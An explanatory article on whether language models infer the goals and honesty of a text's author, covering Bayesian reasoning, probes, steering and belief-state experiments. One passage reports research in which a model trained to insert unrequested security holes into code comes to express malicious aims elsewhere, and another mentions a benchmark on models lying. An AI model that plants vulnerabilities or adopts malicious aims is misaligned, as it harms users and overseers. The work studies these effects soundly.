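# Do language models infer the goals and honesty of a text's author?

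## What it means for a model to track an author's goals and honesty

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. People wrote most of the text it learns from, whether to explain something, to sell something or sometimes to mislead. Their goals affect the wording, so a program that gets good at predicting the wording might also learn to estimate the goals. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have studied whether this happens, and whether it extends to authors who hide their goals. "Author" here means whoever produced the text that the model reads, including a user typing a message to a chatbot or an adviser recommending a pension fund.

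This question matters in practice because people ask models to read reviews, sales emails and news reports for them. A model that treated every author as honest would repeat a sales email's claims as fact.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After billions of such steps, the predictions are very good. To write text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and predicts again.

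A base model has been trained only to predict text. This training rewards it for matching what people wrote, whether or not that is true. Developers usually then train the model as an assistant, first on example dialogues and then on ratings of its answers. The result is a post-trained model, the kind most people use in chatbots. If a base model treats an advertisement's claims as doubtful, it learned to do so by predicting text, but a post-trained model may have learned this from prediction or from the people who rated its answers.

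A language model processes its input through several dozen layers before making a prediction. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. The prediction depends only on the last layer's activations at the last position, so the model has to move everything relevant from the earlier text to that position, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Any estimate of the author that affects the next word must therefore pass through the activations, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent.

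### A reviewer who may be paid

An author's purpose is a latent variable, meaning a hidden fact that shapes the text without appearing in it. Bayes' rule describes how a reader should estimate it from the evidence.

Suppose that four in five reviewers on a shopping site are honest and that sellers pay the rest for praise. Before reading anything, a reader should give "paid" a probability of 0.2. This is the prior. Now the review opens with a gushing sentence, of a kind that has probability 0.2 from an honest reviewer and 0.8 from a paid one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each type of reviewer by the probability of the sentence under that type, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

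P(paid | one gushing sentence) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

The 0.5 is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. The calculation is easier in odds. The sentence is four times as probable from a paid reviewer as from an honest one, so its likelihood ratio is four, and it turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. A second gushing sentence raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, but only if it is independent of the first given the type of reviewer. A copy of the first sentence should hardly change the estimate.

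Judging whether the reviewer is honest or paid helps predict the text that comes next. Suppose the next thing in the review is a discount code with probability 0.05 if the reviewer is honest and 0.5 if the reviewer is paid. At the start, the probability that the reviewer is paid is 0.2, so the predicted probability of a discount code is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. After two gushing sentences, the probability that the reviewer is paid is 0.8, and the predicted probability of a code rises to 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41.

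| Gushing sentences so far | Probability of "paid" | Probability that a discount code comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simpler version of the same structure. A hidden bit determines whether a text gives its subjects' true attributes or attributes picked at random. A predictor that always uses the prior probability ρ that the text is truthful assigns the next true attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, where N is the number of possible attributes. With ρ at 0.5 and ten attributes, this is 0.55. A predictor that applies Bayes' rule does much better because it uses the attributes earlier in the text. One true attribute raises its posterior probability that the text is truthful to about 0.91 and its prediction to about 0.92, while one false attribute lowers the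 prediction to 0.1.

A program could output the same 0.41 for the discount code without computing anything that corresponds to "paid". It might simply have stored the fact that codes often follow gushing. This problem arises throughout the subject.

### Mistakes, lies, misleading truths and fiction

Being paid gives a reviewer an incentive, but a paid reviewer may still love the blender and praise it sincerely, so honesty needs its own definition. Deception here means communication intended to make the audience believe something false, whether or not it contains a false statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard view in philosophy, which is that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. That definition requires the attempt to succeed. The one used here includes failed attempts,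 because the attempt is what matters to a reader judging an author.

Lying is narrower. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but by this definition the prisoner still lied.

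An honest mistake is the reverse, a false statement that the speaker believes. A misleading truth, which philosophers call a palter, deceives without a lie. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Fiction is full of false statements but ordinarily deceives nobody, because the novelist does not intend readers to believe them. Economists similarly distinguish lying from deceiving. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender whose payoff falls for making untruthful statements and, separately, for inducing false beliefs, whatever the message.

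Checking facts does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, and it misses a palter, which misleads with true statements. Language models tend to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty, according to *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025). When models wrongly judged a personal story truthful, they often cited its sincere tone, since such stories contain little that can be checked. An experiment in which every lie is false and every honest statement is true therefore cannot show whether a model is inferring the speaker's honesty or relying on its knowledge of the world.

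### Author, character and model

Inferring the goals and honesty of a text's author is different from inferring those of the people in the text. When the butler in a detective novel lies to the inspector, the novelist isn't deceiving anyone, at least not in the same way. A model needs some grasp of the butler's goals to predict his next line well, but predicting it well doesn't show whether the model has estimated the novelist's goals. Similarly, an honest journalist can accurately quote a swindler. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models infer and use the beliefs and goals behind a text, and applies this single claim to both the agent who produced the text and the agents it mentions. Experiments often test only one of the two, so it is useful to distinguish them.

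The model's own honesty is a separate matter. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures it by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. This assumes that models have beliefs in some meaningful sense. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have the beliefs and intentions that lying requires. Human authors plainly have both, so the dispute doesn't affect the question of whether models track those authors' goals and honesty.

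When a model writes a text, it may be playing a character, which makes the text's author harder to separate from the model. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, then removed the character's description at each decision point and compared the choices. On three choices in four, the model's default was already within what the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. The behaviour of a villain played by a model is therefore evidence about both the villain and the model. What "me" refers to also changes with the role. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers asked one model, under different personas, whether it had written a given text. The model was most likely to claim each persona's text when it was using that same persona, with an average probability of 0.78.

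### Four readings of "tracks"

Saying that a model tracks an author's goals or honesty can mean at least four things, each a stronger claim than the one before. The evidence in the later sections differs in which of these claims it supports.

In the weakest sense, a model tracks an author's goals and honesty if its output *responds to cues* about the author. For example, if someone adds gushing sentences to a review, the model gives discount codes a higher probability, or is more likely to answer "no" when asked whether the reviewer is trustworthy. Behavioural tests can establish that a model responds this way, but a stored association between words would produce the same result.

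The next reading is that the author's goal or honesty is *decodable* from the activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. They record the activations for many reviews that they know to be paid or honest, fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two types, and test it on new reviews. Success means that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. They add that a probe can pick up something that is merely correlated with the property, and that a very flexible probe may compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations.

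On a stricter reading, the model's judgement must also update by the right amount. In the reviewer example, the probability of "paid" should go from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, and a jump to 0.95 after one sentence is as much an error as no movement. This is hard to test on most real text because nobody knows the true likelihoods. The use of the prior is easier to test, because an experimenter can state the prior. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that the share of AI texts was either 20% or 80%. For an ideal observer, that change multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, the same shift that two gushing sentences produce in the reviewer example. Measured in log odds, the base models moved only 6 to 51% of the ideal amount, while five of the six post-trained models moved 1.3 to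 3.9 times that amount. In the reviewer example, where the right answer is 0.8, the base models would have ended between 0.23 and 0.50, and those five post-trained models at 0.91 or more. Laubrock treats the ideal observer as a reference point, not as a standard that every sensible judge must meet, and the size of the shift also depended on the wording of the prompt.

In the strongest sense of tracking, the model's judgement about the author *causes its output*. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. A common choice of direction is the average activation on paid reviews minus the average on honest ones. If adding it makes discount codes more probable, and adding other directions of similar size does not, then the model's judgement about the reviewer plausibly drives its prediction.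 A good probe cannot replace this test. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a probe for truth and found that the features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

These readings can give different results in practice, as in a case from Laubrock that is close to the reviewer example. It used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. Given one review of each kind, probes on the models' activations would rank the pair correctly about 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 50 to 73% for the models' own answers. In all four steering tests, the direction that separated genuine from invented reviews moved the answer no more than control directions did. So the property was decodable, but the answers barely reflected it, and there was no sign that it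 caused them. Even the decodability is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems, because a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes.

The models answered systematically, but they relied on the wrong cues about the author. The base models mostly went by tone and judged positive reviews more truthful than negative ones, although in this collection tone carried no information about who was lying. After post-training, the models that Laubrock analysed for cues favoured long, detailed reviews, although length and detail were no better a guide, and ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue. All of these models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

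A model that meets one of the four readings therefore doesn't necessarily meet the less demanding ones. It could act on an estimate of the author that fits the evidence badly, or have a good estimate and ignore it. A model can also meet each reading to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief similarly, proposing four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and holding that a representation is more belief-like the better it meets them.

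## Why predicting text should require inferring its author, and where the argument stops

The theoretical case for expecting models to track authors starts from how people come to write things. Andreas uses the belief-desire-intention model, a standard account of action in philosophy. An author has beliefs about the world (B) and desires about how it should turn out (D). Together these produce an intention to communicate something (I), and the intention produces an utterance (U). Andreas writes each step as a draw from a probability distribution:

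(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

The first line picks an author from the population, the second picks an intention that suits that author's beliefs and desires, and the third picks words that suit the intention. A paid reviewer might believe that a blender leaks, want her fee, intend readers to think the blender is excellent, and write "Best purchase I ever made!" The intention doesn't have to match the belief, so the model covers liars as well as honest authors.

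A training corpus contains only utterances. Andreas argues that a language model can still learn about the beliefs and goals behind them, because a document usually has one author with one set of beliefs, even though documents across the web contradict each other on almost every subject. Suppose a text is introduced as the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so general facts about vegetables do little to help predict the next sentence. A good prediction depends on what else someone who believes it would think.

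Andreas makes two claims about existing models. The first (C1) is that, while predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. The second (C2) is that these representations affect the prediction, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. Of the four readings of "tracks", C1 is close to decodability and C2 is the causal reading. Neither claim requires the model to update by the right amount.

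Besides a toy experiment with an artificial encyclopedia, Andreas cites work from 2017 in which Radford and colleagues trained a small model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at one extreme or the other made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is good evidence for both claims about the reviewer's expressed attitude, but not about the reviewer's honesty, because a delighted customer and a paid liar express the same attitude.

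Andreas acknowledges several limits. The experiments found only narrow aspects of beliefs and goals, all in English, and the three equations don't cover text written with no particular intention or text that programs generate. Learning hidden variables without labels is also hard. Decades of work on inferring grammar from raw sentences showed that such learning often finds the wrong variables, and that even tens of labelled examples help a great deal. Andreas therefore suggests labelling some training documents with their authors' beliefs and goals.

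### The best predictor averages over authors

Probability theory specifies the best possible prediction. Let z be the author's type, such as honest or paid. Then

P(next token | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next token | text, z)

The sum averages the predictions for each type of author, weighted by the posterior probability of that type. This formula gave the 0.41 probability of a discount code after two gushing sentences. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the same average for dialogue, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals.

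The formula is true whether or not any program computes it. It is connected to language models by the training loss, which for each token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a network trained to minimise this loss on sequences from many hidden sources. The network's expected loss exceeds that of the ideal average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they agree. A network that reaches the minimum therefore predicts as if it were doing Bayesian inference about the source.

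A coin of unknown bias is a simple example of a source to predict. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A network trained on many such coins should approach this rule. Its parameters stay fixed while it reads a new sequence, so the updating has to happen in its activations. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes what such a network stores as sufficient statistics, meaning a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to prediction.

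In the reviewer example, we can calculate how much ignoring the author worsens prediction. After two gushing sentences, a predictor that keeps its prior about the author gives a discount code a probability of 0.14, while one that updates on those sentences gives it 0.41.

| What comes next | Loss without updating (bits) | Loss with updating (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discount code | 2.84 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
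| No code | 0.22 | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Average, with a code 41% of the time | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The update lowers the loss on the code by 1.55 bits. It raises the loss when no code appears, but the average loss still falls by 0.31 bits.

A related calculation gives the most that knowledge of the author could be worth. If someone told the predictor the reviewer's type, the expected saving would be

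H(next token | text) − H(next token | text, z) = I(z; next token | text)

Here H is entropy, the expected loss of the best predictor with that information, and I is mutual information, what the author's type reveals about the next token beyond what the text already reveals. Before the review begins, knowing the type reduces the expected loss in predicting whether a code comes next by 0.155 bits. Averaged over all reviews, a Bayesian reader gains 0.077 of those bits, about half, from reading two sentences. Such reductions in loss create prediction pressure, the push from training towards any internal representation that improves prediction.

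The right output doesn't guarantee a recognisable posterior inside the network. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) divides optimal prediction into a posterior over hidden states and a mapping from each state to next-token probabilities, but a network could produce the same numbers without keeping these two parts separate. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, go further. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activations just before the prediction are approximately a linear function of the log posterior of the hidden concepts behind the text:

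activations ≈ A × log P(concepts | text) + b

This would explain why simple probes and steering directions so often work. But one condition is that the text nearly determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues define ε as 1 minus the posterior probability of the most likely combination of concepts, and the approximation becomes good as ε approaches zero. If the reviewer's type is the only concept counted, ε is 0.02 after two gushing sentences and a discount code, but 0.32 after the two sentences alone. Liu and colleagues also note that a speaker's intent may influence a sentence without being observable in it. Their theorem is therefore least useful when an author hides a goal well.

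### Perfect liars, merged types and rare ones

A paid reviewer could, in theory, write every sentence with exactly the probability that an honest reviewer would. Every passage would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior would stay at 0.2 however long the review ran. Even if comments underneath exposed some of these reviewers, a model couldn't learn to spot them before reading the comments, because the reviews contain no clue about which ones are fake. Most real liars imitate honest writers less perfectly, and in the Chicago hotel reviews, word counts alone were enough to identify most of them.

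Between the perfect liar and the obvious one, there is a ceiling on accuracy that no model can beat. After two sentences, an ideal Bayesian reader classifies 90% of the reviewers in the example correctly, against 80% for someone who calls them all honest. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive such a ceiling for recovering what a speaker means (M) from an utterance (U) without its context (C). The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

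H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who shares the context, and the second is the ambiguity that the context would have resolved. The ceiling falls as their sum grows, and it applies to any representation of the utterance, no matter how much text the model has trained on. Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, where speakers leave out the pronoun a fifth of the time. The ceiling for identifying the intended pronoun was about 93%. A baseline that used the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and decoders using language models' activations did little better.

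Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first part is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. That is reasonable for a message the speaker wants to get across, but a liar tries to hide their motive from the listener, so it can stay uncertain even face to face.

Predicting text also doesn't require separating authors who write the same way for different reasons. Suppose one paid reviewer loves the blender and another thinks it is junk, and both follow the seller's template. Only the second is deceiving anyone, but a model loses no predictive accuracy by treating both as "promotional". Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction, makes this precise by grouping all pasts that give the same probabilities for what comes next. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) describes these groups as the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive information. A trained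 network may keep distinctions it doesn't need for prediction, so it may still represent the two reviewers differently, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

This matters when two authors who look alike in the training text would behave differently elsewhere, for example if a friend privately asked each reviewer whether to buy the blender. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent, and derive bounds on how well the agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in new situations.

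A distinction that improves predictions may still come up too rarely for a network to learn it. Suppose that reviews like these make up one document in 10,000, that the average document has 500 tokens, and that inferring the reviewer's type saves 0.077 bits once per review. Averaged over the corpus, the saving is about 0.000000015 bits per token, so a network could ignore the possibility that a reviewer was paid and still be extremely close to the optimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to predict like an ideal Bayesian. Some setting of its parameters must be able to represent the ideal predictor, and training must find that setting. Genewein and colleagues caution that the largest language models may not fully satisfy either condition, though they expect better models to come closer.

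The sum is probably too pessimistic about deception in general. An author's purpose affects many tokens, and training on advertisements, phishing emails and propaganda could reward the same representation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about personas, which it defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, inferring them can make all of that speaker's text easier to predict. The paper's claim that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas is a hypothesis.

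A program can also predict just as well from a surface cue. If it merely stored how often codes follow gushing praise, it would predict them as well as a program that infers the author was paid. Millière and Buckner discuss an extreme version of this, Ned Block's imaginary machine that answers every question from a huge stored list. They recommend treating such memorisation as the null hypothesis, but conclude that language models do more than memorise.

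Memorizing separate associations takes more capacity as cues multiply. Linking each of twenty cues directly to each of twenty consequences takes 400 associations, while linking them all through a single hidden variable takes only forty. This makes a network of limited size somewhat more likely to form the variable. But the variable could just as easily be "sounds like marketing" as "wants me to believe something false", and these would classify a sincere salesman or a quiet liar differently.

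### Can text alone reveal an intention?

A more basic objection is that intentions aren't in the text at all. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn this relation, because its training data contain only the expressions.

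Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between A and B, two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus becomes very good at predicting B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can handle small talk, but when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus fails because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" to the things they refer to. Their view is that more eavesdropping wouldn't help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world.

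Andreas accepts that models have no direct evidence of authors' mental states, but argues that indirect evidence can be enough. Models learn about grammatical structure without labels, and an author's beliefs and goals similarly leave patterns across a document that a good predictor has to use. Training on text would therefore give a model an approximate map from states of mind to words, which developers could use to build systems that interact with the world. Andreas doesn't claim that this makes the model itself a communicator.

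The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Sorting reviewers into two groups that write differently doesn't require knowing what a blender is, and Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learns "a reflection" of the speakers' intents. They deny that this amounts to grasping an intent. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that whether it does is partly a matter of definition. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) attributes the octopus's failure to some crucial information missing from its data, which makes the problem one about particular training data, and tentatively finds no easy reason in principle why a model couldn't learn to understand. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses another reply, that relations among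 a model's internal representations might correspond to relations among things in the world.

For deception, it is most useful to ask how much the text reveals about the writer's intention. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that models succeed at some tests of intended meaning because the wording in those tests carries a lot of information about it. A large corpus also contains confessions, exposés and court records, which connect words like "paid" and "lied" to particular passages. Bender and Koller similarly concede that a learner equipped to recognise tests in a code repository, which list inputs with their correct outputs, could learn part of what the programs mean.

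Today's assistants can usually give A sensible advice about the bear, so Bender and Koller's objection no longer applies straightforwardly to the models people use. The assistants' success doesn't refute the objection as stated, though, because most of them have also learned from human ratings, and many from images.

### How post-training complicates the evidence

The derivation above applies to models trained to match a corpus. Post-training instead trains the model to produce answers that its developers want. Kang and colleagues argue that this largely disconnects the personality in the model's output from the text it has just read. They compared seven base models (7 to 24 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned human replies about as much probability per token as their own samples. The post-trained models assigned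 very high probability to their own replies and much less to human ones. So a post-trained model's next-token probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would write next. The averaging formula predicts the base models' better match, but this match doesn't show that they infer the speaker's goals, because a good model of conversational style could match equally well.

The internal representations may survive post-training even though the outputs change. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) likewise describes a model "adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say". Marks and colleagues report that an activation direction associated with the Assistant also exists in base models,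 where it seems to represent helpful human characters. They warn that not all representations carry over, and that those that do may simply be easier for researchers to find.

On this account, training examples are evidence about an author. Training a model to insert security holes into code without being asked can make it express malicious aims in unrelated conversations, because a malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to write such code. The effect disappears if the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Both kinds of programmer would comply with that request, so the code is little evidence of malice (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The result fits the idea that models infer the character behind a text, but the character here is the model's own Assistant, and the experiment doesn't test how the model judges anyone else.

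This limits what a test on a chatbot can show about prediction pressure. A chatbot that passes may have learned the skill from raters' feedback rather than from prediction. One that takes a paid review at face value may still have a representation of the reviewer's motive from pretraining, but have since learned not to act on it, for example because raters preferred agreeable answers. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version separates these possibilities better than testing either alone. However, base models are becoming less reliable for this comparison, since developers can add invented stories about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text, as Marks and colleagues recommend.

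## Models trained on artificial authors whose beliefs are known

Nobody knows the correct posterior for the author of a real text, so some researchers use artificial authors. They write a program that generates text by fixed rules, train a small model on the output, and use Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the author after each token. They can then compare that posterior with the model's activations. These small models get no post-training, so whatever they learn about the authors comes from predicting text.

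### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tried a very simple version, using an imaginary encyclopedia of statements like "cats are mammals". A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest (type O) believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and used them to train an LSTM with 512 hidden units, an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time. The articles didn't state the author's type.

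Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. If the network had generated statements without regard to author type, almost every article would have mixed statements from both sets and so looked like type O.

A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. This is probably as good as possible. If each token is a whole statement, and A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will draw all five statements from the same set one time in 16. Even an ideal reader will then take that author for type A or B, which limits accuracy to about 98%.

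Andreas also started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles. It then produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time. So the hidden state, from which the author's type could be decoded, also affected the output.

However, these authors differ only in which statements they list, so "written by an A-type author" means the same as "about the A topics". They are also all sincere and have no goal beyond listing what they believe.

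### Following a belief state through a sequence

The encyclopedia probe checks whether the network settles on the right author, but not whether its estimate changes by the right amount as the text goes on. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a token at each step. This is roughly like a writer whose mood changes partway through a letter, where the reader sees the words but not the mood.

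One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05, and then produces a letter. State 1 produces A with probability 0.85 and the other letters with probability 0.075 each, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way.

An ideal reader needs to remember only three numbers, the current probabilities of the three states. Together they make up the belief state, η. After a letter x, the reader updates it with

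η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total. This is the same calculation as for the paid reviewer, except that the hidden fact can change between tokens.

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
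| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |

Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, each with 64 activations per position. They then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the ideal reader's belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

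A linear fit on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

In Mess3, every belief state gives a different prediction for the next letter, so the map might only have recovered the network's prediction. A process called RRXOR removes this ambiguity because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The distances between belief states in the network's activations closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched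 the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that made no difference to the next token but would matter later. This is relevant to deception, because an early sign of fraud in an email may barely change the next word yet make a request for money more likely ten lines later.

In the RRXOR experiment, no single layer represented the belief states well, and they showed up only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. The researchers also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network isn't tracking something. They didn't test whether the networks they trained used their belief states to make predictions.

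### From toy sequences to natural-looking text

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer might build a belief state. It interprets attention, which moves information between token positions, as moving information within the triangle.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer's beliefs about two agents affect its predictions. Each agent was a simple automaton that reacted to the other's last output. A transformer trained on the resulting sequences held a separate belief state for each agent, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's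 original prediction and the one an ideal reader would make from the new belief, although some other processes were not steerable in this way.

Separate beliefs also take fewer numbers to represent. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent chooses between two outputs, a joint belief about the pair needs up to 17 numbers, while two separate beliefs need only 7. A model that reads dialogue would therefore benefit from tracking the speakers separately. But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of sequences, however it arose, can be described as two agents interacting. Finding two separate belief states inside a model therefore doesn't prove that two agents wrote the text.

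Existing language models can track hidden states too, even for processes they have probably never seen. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* describes an experiment in which six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Installing a different belief state shifted the predictions towards those implied by that state, while installing a random one did not.

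Most deceptive emails are much shorter than 5,000 tokens, and the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well. The shift in predictions might also have come only from the part of the belief state that determines the next-token probabilities. In most cases, a simple readout from the activations predicted the sequence better than the model's own output. Laubrock found a similar gap with the hotel reviews.

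To produce text closer to prose than random letters, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the steering switched to a neighbouring one. The text looked ordinary, but the direction slightly changed the choice of words. Since Jerpelea controlled the switching and could compute the writer model's word probabilities under each direction, the exact posterior over directions was known.

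A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, tracked the posterior imperfectly. The best probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for random guessing. The ideal reader had an unfair advantage because it had access to the writer model's exact probabilities. The task was also hard because evidence accumulated slowly. Based on Jerpelea's estimate of the evidence in each token, it would take roughly 14 to 28 tokens to provide as much evidence as one gushing sentence from the reviewer example, and the direction would often have changed by then.

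Most of the model's success came from recognising the current style. A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of about 0.08 to the main model having learned which direction tends to follow which. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to track a faint, unlabelled slant in ordinary-looking text, but it leaves open whether a model would do the same for a slant that came from a writer's goal.

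### Learning that a text is unreliable

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, the hidden variable is also a property of the text, namely whether the attributes it states are true or random. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues left out all cues of style, so a network can detect a false text only by comparing it with facts it has memorised from other texts. When 99% of the texts were true, their network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500. The separation still emerged when only one text in a thousand was false, so a rare kind of author isn't necessarily too rare to learn about, at least in a setting this small.

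Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaved as this account predicts. When two false sentences preceded a factual statement, the model assigned the correct ending less than a quarter of the probability it did after true sentences. Steering the model along the direction from false to true statements raised that probability again. The model may have inferred that the author was unreliable, or it may have continued a pattern of wrong answers.

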